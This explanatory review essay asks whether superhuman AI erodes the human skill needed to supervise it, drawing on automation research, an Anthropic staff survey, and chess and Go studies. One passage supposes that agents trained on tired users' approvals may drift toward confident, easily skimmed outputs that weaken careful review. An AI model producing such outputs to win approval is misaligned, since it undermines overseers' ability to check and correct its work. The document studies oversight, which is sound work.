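# Whether superhuman AI erodes the human expertise needed to supervise it

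## The question and the argument behind it

When an AI system becomes better than people at a task, people tend to hand the task over and supervise the system instead. Supervision takes skill, which people mostly gain by doing the work themselves. Researchers in medicine, software and AI safety have therefore asked whether superhuman AI erodes the human expertise needed to supervise it.

Software engineering already has examples. In April 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shipped more than 800 fixes to the company's own software and cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls on another) by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the one engineer overseeing the work estimated it would have taken a person four years. People struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in their heads at once, which also limits their ability to review the fixes.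 Whoever approves such work is vouching for something they could not have produced themselves in any reasonable time.

People supervise AI both during training and in use. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one rewards the model for being convincing. Once a model is in use, people also approve what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and that organisations using those systems assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence and training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how that person stays competent once AI does the routine work.

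### Terms

A superhuman AI outperforms the best people at a given task, though it may do so at only one task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic still found Claude well behind people at choosing which research goals to pursue.

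Unaided skill is how well a person does the task without the AI. Assisted performance is how well the person and the AI do it together. Evaluative skill is the ability to tell whether someone else's answer, here the AI's, is right.

Assisted performance and unassisted skill can move in opposite directions. In *Stack Underflow*, Jarett Malouf (2026) describes his work as an engineer at a large technology company, where he pastes colleagues' questions into an AI agent and so holds technical conversations that would otherwise be beyond him. His assisted performance has gone up. But when he took a simple coding test, he gave up on it. After more than a decade of programming, he could no longer write a tree, a basic branching data structure, in Java, although he could still have taught someone else how the solution works. It is less clear what happened to his evaluative skill, because explaining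 a solution is different from finding the flaw in an agent's version of it, and the test did not measure the latter. This is also one person's account of a single test, with no earlier score for comparison.

Deskilling, which Malouf reports, is the loss of a skill a person once had. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work from the start. Upskilling is a lasting gain in unaided skill from working or training with AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing deskilling and never-skilling together with a third risk, mis-skilling, in which a person learns the AI's mistakes as good practice. Never-skilling mainly threatens trainees, but it can also affect an experienced doctor who meets a condition they never learned to recognise.

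Some authors use "deskilling" more loosely. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* quotes a definition that requires only that clinicians have "reduced opportunities to exercise particular skills". Under that definition, any machine that successfully takes over skilled work deskills people, whether or not their ability declines.

### The argument in four steps

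The worry has the form of a chain:

1. People practise a task less when a better machine does it.
2. Less practice lowers their unaided skill, or stops beginners from acquiring it.
3. Judging the machine's work requires that skill.
4. Nothing else can take the skill's place.

If all four hold, people become worse supervisors as they hand over more work.

Evidence from different fields tests different links in the argument. Chess, Go and poker test the claim that people practise less, because players can train with the machine and still play the game themselves. Evidence on the link between practice and skill comes from airline pilots, from endoscopists (the doctors who perform colonoscopies), and from beginners in programming and schoolwork. Radiologists check a machine that is usually right, so their errors indicate how much checking depends on the checker's own ability. Scalable oversight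 refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge alone, often with help from other AI. If it works, the claim that nothing can replace human skill is false. Deliberate training could also prevent the loss of skill in the first place, by supplying practice that the job no longer provides.

All of this is a matter of degree, since a reviewer can lose some skill and still have enough. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* lists three questions that existing accounts leave open: how much verification ability an organisation needs when an automated check fails, how long that ability lasts, and how long it takes to rebuild. Without rough answers, the four steps indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

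### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She observed that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators still have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

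An operator who takes over an automated process needs manual skill. An experienced operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, starting with fine judgement of the size and timing of adjustments, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now be, in effect, a novice. This loss of skill matters at take-over because something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

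Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge, which is harder to recall when it is rarely used. People come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, and they mostly forget classroom teaching that lacks practical exercises. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no such chance. Bainbridge also observed that the automated systems of her day were monitored by former manual operators. The systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The loss of existing skills is now called deskilling, and the failure to acquire them in the first place is called never-skilling.

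Monitoring is also difficult, though it looks easier. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task". Where engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so nobody can verify them in real time. The operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not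 good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to evaluate the computer's decisions.

An operator whose skills had not faded at all would still face this last problem. Deskilling widens the gap between the person and the machine, but preventing deskilling does not close it. For systems well beyond human level, the gap may be a larger problem than deskilling. This is easy to overlook because most recent versions of the argument focus on deskilling.

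As remedies, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, engineers could make it decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She expected training to cost the most where automation works best, because operators there almost never intervene.

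### From control rooms to AI agents

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, returned to the paper with case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology, looking for ironies that persisted. With language models, the argument moved into office work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies it to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Agents take the routine jobs and leave people the unusual cases and the failures, without the daily contact with the work that would prepare them. Junior staff also learn on the routine jobs, so people would eventually be able to delegate work but not judge the result.

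Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found the same concern among its own staff when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them in August 2025. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published that December, describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may waste away through relying on it. The interviews suggest how this might happen. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the bug, but learns how the system works along the way. When Claude goes straight to the bug, the engineer misses that learning. The interviews also show why understanding the system matters. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing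 a talented junior might suggest and only an experienced colleague would recognise as a problem.

This is thin evidence of deskilling. Nobody tested the engineers' skills. The survey was not anonymous, the participants worked for the company whose product they were describing, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to the models of mid-2025, so most were still checking closely. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, with engineers directing and reviewing, so the loss of practice is much better documented there than the loss of skill that is supposed to follow.

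In July 2026 the argument reached a policy audience with the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. Its central example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and at some point loses the ability to sense when someone has left out a clause on purpose. The article goes further than the Anthropic study, concluding that better AI can weaken oversight because each gain in capability raises the standard the overseer must meet while removing the practice that would help them meet it. But the lawyer is hypothetical, and the article's figures, which show AI systems overtaking experts on science and programming tests, provide little evidence about whether reviewers are getting worse.

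Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their claim covers failures of attention as well as loss of skill. The person supervising an agent has to follow a long stream of plans and actions, generated faster than anyone can read it, while repeatedly being asked for permission. After enough of these requests, people stop looking closely at what they approve, even if their skill is intact.

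Mitchell and colleagues also connect supervision back to training. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign that the agent did well, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those make careful review less likely the next time. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as what people approve differs from what is correct. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and argue that it could form, but they do not show a deployed system in which it has.

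### The calculator comparison

The standard reply is that people have always given up skills to machines and have rarely missed them. The usual example is mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator. Some engineers in the Anthropic study took this view of their own trade. One admitted to losing skills and added, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another compared the change to the arrival of higher-level programming languages, after which most programmers lost a deep understanding of how a computer handles memory but kept writing software. In an essay excerpted in Bownds's *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), Kwame Anthony Appiah argues more broadly that human capability lies in networks as much as in individuals, and that no single person knows how to make even a pencil.

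It is not clear that calculators did much harm to people's arithmetic. The World Economic Forum article assumes that calculators dulled this skill within a generation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at both calculation and problem-solving. Those pupils were still taking mathematics lessons, so the studies provide little evidence about adults who have relied on a calculator for thirty years. But they are evidence against any general rule that handing work to a machine destroys the skill.

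Generative AI may still be different. Margondai and colleagues note that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their thoughts, whereas a language model composes them too. They regard this as a hypothesis with early and limited support. Mitchell and colleagues give a more practical reason to doubt that people will simply adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

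The bigger problem with the comparison is that hardly anyone supervises a calculator. It does a fully specified job reliably, so a person who has forgotten long division loses little more than one way of getting the answer. An engineer who approves an agent's code is there to check it. An engineer at Anthropic drew this distinction, and worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely for work that mattered. Appiah's pencil example has the same problem. The network functions because someone at each point, such as the forester or the chemist, knows their part, and it would be a different network if none of them did.

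The calculator example shows that we can give up some skills, but not which ones. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that relying on a calculator is fine and that only what it calls fundamental skills need protecting. A list of "non-negotiable" skills in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, includes the ability to verify a calculation, which is the part of arithmetic a supervisor would want to keep. The engineer who no longer needed the old skills also thought people could recover them if they ever needed to. That may be true of someone who learned to program by hand, but a junior colleague who never did would have to learn from scratch.

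## Chess: practising against and reviewing with a stronger machine

Chess players have had machines better than themselves for longer than almost anyone. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and engines have become much stronger since. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) calculates that Magnus Carlsen at his peak would win about 12 games in 1,000 against Stockfish 16, a free engine.

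Players may not consult an engine during tournament games, except in a few events where people and engines compete as teams. Titles and prize money therefore still depend on unaided skill, which gives players a strong reason to maintain it. This makes chess a good case for studying whether training with a stronger machine improves people who will later have to perform alone.

Chess players train with engines in three main ways. They play against them, since an engine is available at any hour. They use them to review finished games, seeing what each move gained or lost and what they should have played instead. They also use them to prepare openings, finding strong early moves to learn before facing a particular opponent. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who grew up in Russia without these tools, has listed tireless sparring partners and encyclopedic opening books among the advantages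 younger players have.

### Ratings and centipawn loss

Chess has two different measures of skill. The first is the Elo rating, which runs from about 800 for a novice to nearly 2,900 for a world champion. A player rated d points above an opponent has a predicted score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw worth half a point. A lead of 200 points gives a predicted score of 0.76. After the game, the player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Because the prediction depends only on the rating gap, ratings would not change if every player improved by the same amount overnight.

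The second measure, average centipawn loss, compares a player's moves with an engine's. An engine evaluates a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers favouring White. If White's best move would keep the evaluation at +50, but White plays a move that lowers it to +20, that move loses 30 centipawns. If White plays four moves with losses of 0, 30, 0 and 10, the average is 10. Lower is better, and zero means every move matched the engine's first choice.

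A player can improve this average without playing any better. If White plays another four moves without error in an obviously drawn position, the average falls from 10 to 5. Anbarci and Ismail (2022), in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, therefore prefer to add up the losses, which gives 0.4 pawns in both cases.

Their own example shows another limitation. Centipawn loss measures distance from perfect play, so a sensible human decision can score badly on it. In the last slow game of the 2018 world championship, Carlsen stood about a pawn better against Fabiano Caruana and offered a draw. The draw took the evaluation to zero, so by this measure he lost a pawn's worth of advantage. But he was much stronger at fast chess, which would decide a tied match, and he won the tie-break 3–0.

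### Chess computers in West and East

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977. In the Soviet Union they remained almost unobtainable until 1989, because Western countries restricted exports of electronics and no Soviet manufacturer made a competitive machine. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this difference in access to test whether the machines made people better at chess. Their data cover over 20,000 tournament players and over 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000. They compared how players' results changed in the two regions as computers arrived, allowing for age and trends that affected everyone.

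Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on average. This is a small gain, making a player rated 2,000 about three per cent more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. But Gaessler and Piezunka knew only where players lived, not who owned a computer, so the average includes people who never used one. The effect on actual users was probably larger.

The timing makes the result fairly convincing. Western and Soviet players showed no systematic difference before 1977. Western players pulled ahead while only they had chess computers, and the difference disappeared after 1989. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time gained, and they gained more in countries with few chess events, where human training partners were scarce.

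Evidence from the moves is weaker. Average centipawn loss fell by about 0.4 with access, which could easily be chance. It fell more clearly, by 0.7, in games where the player had White. People usually took White against early computers, which always opened the same way when they had White, so one would expect the practice to show in those games. However, the difference between the White and Black results could also be chance.

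Players trained on computers were also slightly worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss put it among the worst tenth. When an opponent blundered, the chance of winning rose by 32 percentage points for players without access to computers and by about 30 points for players with access. The proposed explanation is that human partners, unlike computers, make careless mistakes when they are tired or distracted, so people who practised on computers had less experience of punishing them. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, which would have reduced that experience further.

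This drawback was much smaller than the benefit. The estimates imply that, even in games where the opponent blundered, players with access were about five percentage points more likely to win than players without it. The explanation is a reasonable guess, since nobody observed the training. It still matters for supervision, because a supervisor has to notice occasional mistakes in work that is usually good, and practising with a partner that rarely makes mistakes may be poor preparation.

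Most of these machines were not superhuman. The first ones played at amateur level at best, and grandmaster strength came later. The study is about players training with a machine stronger than they were, and in the 1980s even a fairly weak machine could beat many players.

### Accuracy at the top

World championship games give a rough picture of how accuracy at the top has changed. Anbarci and Ismail ran Stockfish 16 on about 25,000 moves from matches played between 1910 and 2018. Their aim was to propose a new tie-break, so they published totals for the matches that ended level. Dividing those totals by the number of games gives the following:

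| Match | Games | Pawns lost per game by each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1910, Schlechter–Lasker | 10 | 5.1 and 15.2 |
| 1951, Botvinnik–Bronstein | 24 | 10.2 and 6.0 |
| 1954, Botvinnik–Smyslov | 24 | 4.8 and 5.0 |
| 1987, Kasparov–Karpov | 24 | 3.9 and 3.7 |
| 2004, Leko–Kramnik | 14 | 8.4 and 1.6 |
| 2006, Topalov–Kramnik | 12 | 3.4 and 19.2 |
| 2012, Anand–Gelfand | 12 | 3.5 and 3.7 |
| 2016, Karjakin–Carlsen | 12 | 3.5 and 3.4 |
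| 2018, Carlsen–Caruana | 12 | 2.3 and 2.3 |

Play was more accurate in the recent matches than in the early ones, and most accurate in 2018, but it is hard to tell from these figures how much engines contributed. Kasparov and Karpov in 1987, before any engine could beat them, were nearly as accurate as the players of 2012 and 2016. Kramnik has both the best and the worst figure in the table, two years apart, so a few wild positions can probably outweigh everything else. Draws have also become more common in championship matches, and short, quiet draws leave less room for error.

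Top players credit engines with changing how they play. Discussing the influence of Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero in June 2019, Carlsen said he had become "a very different player in terms of style" (quoted in Bilalić, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*).

### More draws after Stockfish 12

The best recent evidence on ordinary tournament players comes from their draw rate. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version of the engine to evaluate positions with a neural network. It was free, ran on a laptop, and was roughly 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) examined 3.9 million slow tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. About 24 per cent ended in draws before the pandemic and about 28 per cent after it. Ratings hardly changed, with the median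 falling from 1951 to 1928.

Ratings stayed flat, as one would expect if nearly everyone had improved together. Stronger players draw more often, so a rise in draws can be evidence of a shared improvement that ratings don't measure. After the pandemic, players rated 2,000 drew about as often as players rated 2,144 had before it, and players rated 1,700 drew about as often as those rated 1,906 had. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that draws also rose by about four percentage points among pairs of players who met with the same colours both before and after the pandemic, so the increase does not come mainly from a change in who was playing.

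Stockfish 12 came out in the middle of the pandemic, when most face-to-face tournaments had stopped, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Players moved online and may have come back with different openings, different study habits or less appetite for risk. The researchers had only the results of games, not the moves or any record of who used an engine, and they describe the new Stockfish as a candidate explanation. They found no rule change that would account for the extra draws, and the higher rate lasted until the end of 2023, which counts against a brief period of rustiness. But cautious play can also produce draws, so a higher draw rate does not by itself show that people played better. Measuring centipawn loss in the same games would be a more direct test. Draws almost never happen in Go, so researchers studying that game had to grade the moves.

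Ben-Moshe and Genesove also describe a change in how players treat the engine's advice. Before 2020, players sometimes doubted its evaluations, particularly in closed positions, where plans unfold slowly. Afterwards they could assume that the recommended move was best, and their preparation shifted from questioning it to understanding it. Ben-Moshe and Genesove do not measure this shift, but if it happened, players were getting less practice at deciding when the machine is wrong, though their own play may have been improving. That is a good exchange for a chess player, but it would be a worse one for somebody whose job is to check the machine.

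### Who reviews their games, and whether it helps

A person playing against a computer has to find every move themselves, but can have a computer review a finished game with a click. Riedl and Bogert studied this kind of review on Lichess, a free chess site where any player can ask Stockfish to analyse a finished game. Lichess shows that someone requested an analysis but not who, so they used games between people and bots, in which the person almost certainly made the request. Their data covered 403,010 games by 52,251 people, with at most the first 50 bot games from each person.

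People asked for a review of 15 per cent of these games, and the most common number of reviews per person was zero. They were more likely to ask for one after a win (21 per cent) than after a loss (11 per cent). Stronger players were more likely than weaker ones to review their losses.

In the raw data, each past review of a loss was associated with later play that was 0.05 points more accurate on a 100-point scale. Each past review of a win was associated with later play that was less accurate by the same amount, so the two effects cancelled out when wins and losses were combined.

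However, keen players may both review more of their losses and improve faster for other reasons. Riedl and Bogert tried to separate the effect of reviewing from that of motivation by predicting when a player would use the feature. Their predictors included whether the player had used it before and how many games other people analysed that day, which drops when the servers have trouble. They used whatever these predictors could not explain as a stand-in for motivation. After they controlled for it, the benefit of reviewing losses and the harm of reviewing wins both disappeared. They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the reviews.

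That conclusion is less certain than the raw pattern. The method assumes that the predictors affect later play only through reviewing, but people may discover the review button just when they start to take chess seriously. The period was also short. Players took 53 days on average to complete 50 games, so the study could easily miss a benefit that takes a year to appear.

The findings of the two large studies also differ on who gains most. From 1980 to 1988, the spread of ratings grew about half as much in Western Europe as in the Soviet Union, which Gaessler and Piezunka take as a sign that weaker players with access to chess computers were catching up. On Lichess, the link between reviewing games and improvement was nearly twice as strong for the better half of players, before any correction for motivation, so Riedl and Bogert expect reviews to widen the skill gap. The difference may arise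 because playing a computer makes even unenthusiastic players think, whereas they can skim a review.

Reviewing also seems to make people play more alike. Riedl and Bogert measured the variety of openings across the site in the 15 days before and after 42 software updates. Variety fell after the 24 updates whose release notes contained the word "analysis" and rose after the other 18. This is a crude way to identify updates that affected the analysis feature, but they also found that people who had done more reviews repeated their own openings more often. If supervisors all learned from one system, a second opinion from a colleague might be worth less than it seems.

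### Lines that people cannot follow

Weaker players may also get less from reviews because they cannot follow them. An engine backs up its evaluation with a line, the sequence of best moves for both sides, and the evaluation holds only if the players find those moves. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, modelled how hard this is. In the model, the probability of finding the best move depends on its lead over the second-best move:

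probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/r))

Here r, the coarseness of the player's judgement, is what Barthelemy set at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. If the best move leads by 50 centipawns at every step of a line with four moves by each side, an expert finds each move with probability 0.993 and the whole line about 95 per cent of the time. A beginner finds each move with probability 0.62 and the whole line about 2 per cent of the time.

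Barthelemy treated a line as too demanding if a player's chance of finding all of it was below one in sixteen. He applied the model to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. In most positions, the lines were too demanding for beginners and intermediate players. Experts could mostly manage them, except when the evaluation was close to level, and about 64 per cent of positions were within one pawn of level. An evaluation of +80 may therefore be correct but useless, because White's advantage depends on a series of moves that White will not find.

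These figures come from assumptions about players and were not tested on people. The model also includes only the two best moves at each step, and finding a line unaided is harder than understanding it when it is shown on screen. Even so, the results suggest that engine advice is most usable for people who already play well.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, asked whether the best players could learn ideas that only a machine had. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations.

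Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, hoping to find ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and several inferior ones. The network represents each position in these lines as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, that could be used to distinguish the preferred line from the others. At each step, multiplying v and z entry by entry and adding the products must give a total at least as high for the preferred line as for the inferior ones. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the condition. Many lists satisfy it, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. They call this list a concept.

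Most of these concepts were of little use, so the researchers kept only those that could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the later version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating it. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, keeping the concept only if this version improved more than a copy trained on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

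Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted the basic patterns in its internal numbers for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones did, however many patterns the researchers used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes is unusual compared with that sample of human games, although a grandmaster may already have thought of it.

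Schut and colleagues then turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The player then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not reveal which score belonged to which player.

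| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero put a bishop on a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached directly. The detour lured the pawn forward and weakened the opposing king's shelter, which later allowed a queen sacrifice. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called its move "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance had spoiled. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

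All four players improved, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the study, presents this as proof that such teaching works "at the highest human level". But the tests were very small. Three players had 12 puzzles in each test, and the fourth had 16 and solved only one more after the teaching. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after.

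The study also had no control group of players who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have picked up a general hint, that the answer would be something they would normally reject, without learning the particular concepts. On one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first test but missed it in the second. The researchers did not test the players again later or check whether the ideas appeared in their games.

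The grandmasters' comments may be more relevant to supervision than their scores. The players could often explain what was good about a plan they had failed to find, which suggests that experts can judge work that is somewhat better than their own. But AlphaZero's move was always the right answer in this experiment. Schut and colleagues never showed the players a convincing line with a mistake in it, so they did not test whether the players would catch one.

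## Go: adopting a machine's ideas

Professional Go players had about a year to get used to machines stronger than themselves, while chess players had decades. Go is a board game that originated in China at least 3,000 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture a group of them by occupying the last empty point next to it.

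In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee had expected to win all five, since earlier Go programs played no better than amateurs. DeepMind published a paper on how AlphaGo worked but did not release the program. Professionals first got a superhuman engine to practise with in February 2017, through an update to the public program Leela. Leela Zero and KataGo followed. For any position, these engines show a few good moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely next moves. As in chess, players may not use them during a match, so the studies below measure unaided skill.

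Because the change was sudden, play before and after it is easier to compare in Go than in chess, where machines improved gradually. But nearly every professional gained access at once, so Go has no group like the Soviet chess players who lacked it.

### Seventy years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. In every position KataGo picked its own best move. It then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the player actually chose. The Decision Quality Index (DQI) subtracts the difference from a perfect score:

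DQI = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 49 per cent, the DQI is 97. The index is much like centipawn loss in chess, but it measures the drop in the chance of winning instead of fractions of a pawn.

The quality of professional play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, which surprised the researchers. It then rose sharply. The calculation accounts for differences between individual players, so an influx of talented newcomers does not explain the rise.

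Shin and colleagues also looked for new ideas by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played in any earlier recorded game. These novel moves tend to come later as the record grows, because more openings have a precedent. After superhuman engines arrived, novel moves suddenly came earlier.

Novel moves also became much better. Before 2016, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower on the index than other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which left novel moves only about 0.09 points behind. One possible reason is that players had learned to judge unfamiliar positions better. Another is that players had already seen these moves on a screen at home, so the moves were new only to the public record.

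### Testing whether players only memorised

The difference between these explanations matters for supervision because someone who has memorised correct answers can recognise them again but cannot judge an answer to a new question. Shin and colleagues therefore tested in several ways whether memorisation could explain the improvement.

The first analysis excluded every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The quality of the remaining moves rose similarly after 2016, so players did not improve only by playing the engine's top move more often. They may still have copied the engine, because it displays several good moves and the analysis counts a player who copies its second choice as having departed from it.

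They also divided each game into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, yet quality still rose in the blocks from move 21 to move 50. Memorising long sequences therefore can't fully explain the improvement. But professionals also memorise corner patterns, and a position can be new as a whole even if the player has studied the pattern in each corner.

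Another test measured how well players replied when both sides had followed KataGo's choices for a few moves and the opponent then played something else. Players who had memorised only the engine's main line should have replied no better than players did before 2016, but the replies improved. Players could therefore cope with at least the first departure from a memorised line, although they might have prepared for common departures too, since engines also show the best answers to weaker moves.

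The increase in novelty passed similar checks. It remained when Shin and colleagues counted only novel moves that KataGo would not have chosen, and when they added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the record. They dated those moves just before superhuman AI arrived, so that ideas from the engine games no longer counted as new. Those games are only a small sample of the games an engine could play, though.

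Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation. The tests support this modest conclusion. Professionals learned something that carried over to positions they had not seen before, but the tests do not show how much of this was understanding and how much was a larger stock of local patterns and prepared replies.

### The size of the gain

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied the years around the release of Leela more closely. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, the average move lowered the player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 per cent, and the improvement peaked at 1.3 points.

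Players also made about a third fewer errors per game. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's chance of winning dropped by at least ten percentage points from one of their moves to the next. The largest drop in a game shrank by 22 per cent.

The moves of players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than those of older players, depending on the calculation. Professionals at every skill level improved, but the weakest closed slightly more of their gap to the engine (up to 49 per cent) than the strongest tenth did (up to 45 per cent).

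The case that engines caused the improvement is good but indirect, because nobody recorded who trained with an engine or for how long. Players chose the engine's first suggestion more often after the release. Play improved more in China and South Korea than in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. When a weaker program, Crazy Stone, came out in 2015, professional play did not improve. Crazy Stone had a rating of just under 2,000, against about 3,800 for the best human players. Early chess computers also helped only players who were weaker than the machine.

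Players who have studied engines may get better grades from an engine simply because they have adopted its preferences. Wins are a more independent measure. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones before the release and 58.5 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for rank and other differences, the increase was 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves account for only about a fifth of this increase. The rest may come from stronger play later in the game, or from something unrelated to engines, such as young players approaching their best years while older ones declined.

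### After the opening

Choi and colleagues also extended their comparison of younger and older players beyond the opening. The younger players' extra gain was 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.05 over the first 180. This implies an extra gain of roughly 0.02 points per move after move 30, a tenth of the gain in the opening. *PGD* (2022), a paper introducing a large dataset of professional games, shows the same pattern in how often players matched the engine's moves. After 2016 they did so far more often in the first 50 moves, but only a little more often after that.

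Some players doubt that people have become much better at Go. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), the competitive player and blogger TuesdayBornWhale argues that the data from Shin and colleagues point to a minimal effect on human performance. A commenter on Ashe Vazquez Nuñez's *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026) says that all of the improvement comes before move 60, where people can imitate what they have memorised. On this view, professionals could be said to understand the moves only if they kept up their higher standard after the memorised part ended.

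Choi and colleagues explain the pattern differently. Players have the most options and the fewest clues when the board is almost empty, so they used to rely on rules of thumb there, and the engine had more to correct. Later the stones on the board narrow the choice, and good players can work out more for themselves. Both explanations predict large gains early and small ones late, so the size of the gains cannot show which is right. The claim that players did not improve at all later in the game looks too strong, since the younger players' extra gain did not quite disappear. Still, most of the measured learning is in the part of the game that is easiest to prepare, which matters when Go is used as evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system.

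### New corner patterns, and fewer of them

Go players begin in the corners, where they follow standard sequences called joseki that generations of professionals worked out. A good joseki leaves both sides with an equal chance of winning. Players judged this balance from experience until engines could estimate each side's chance of winning as a number.

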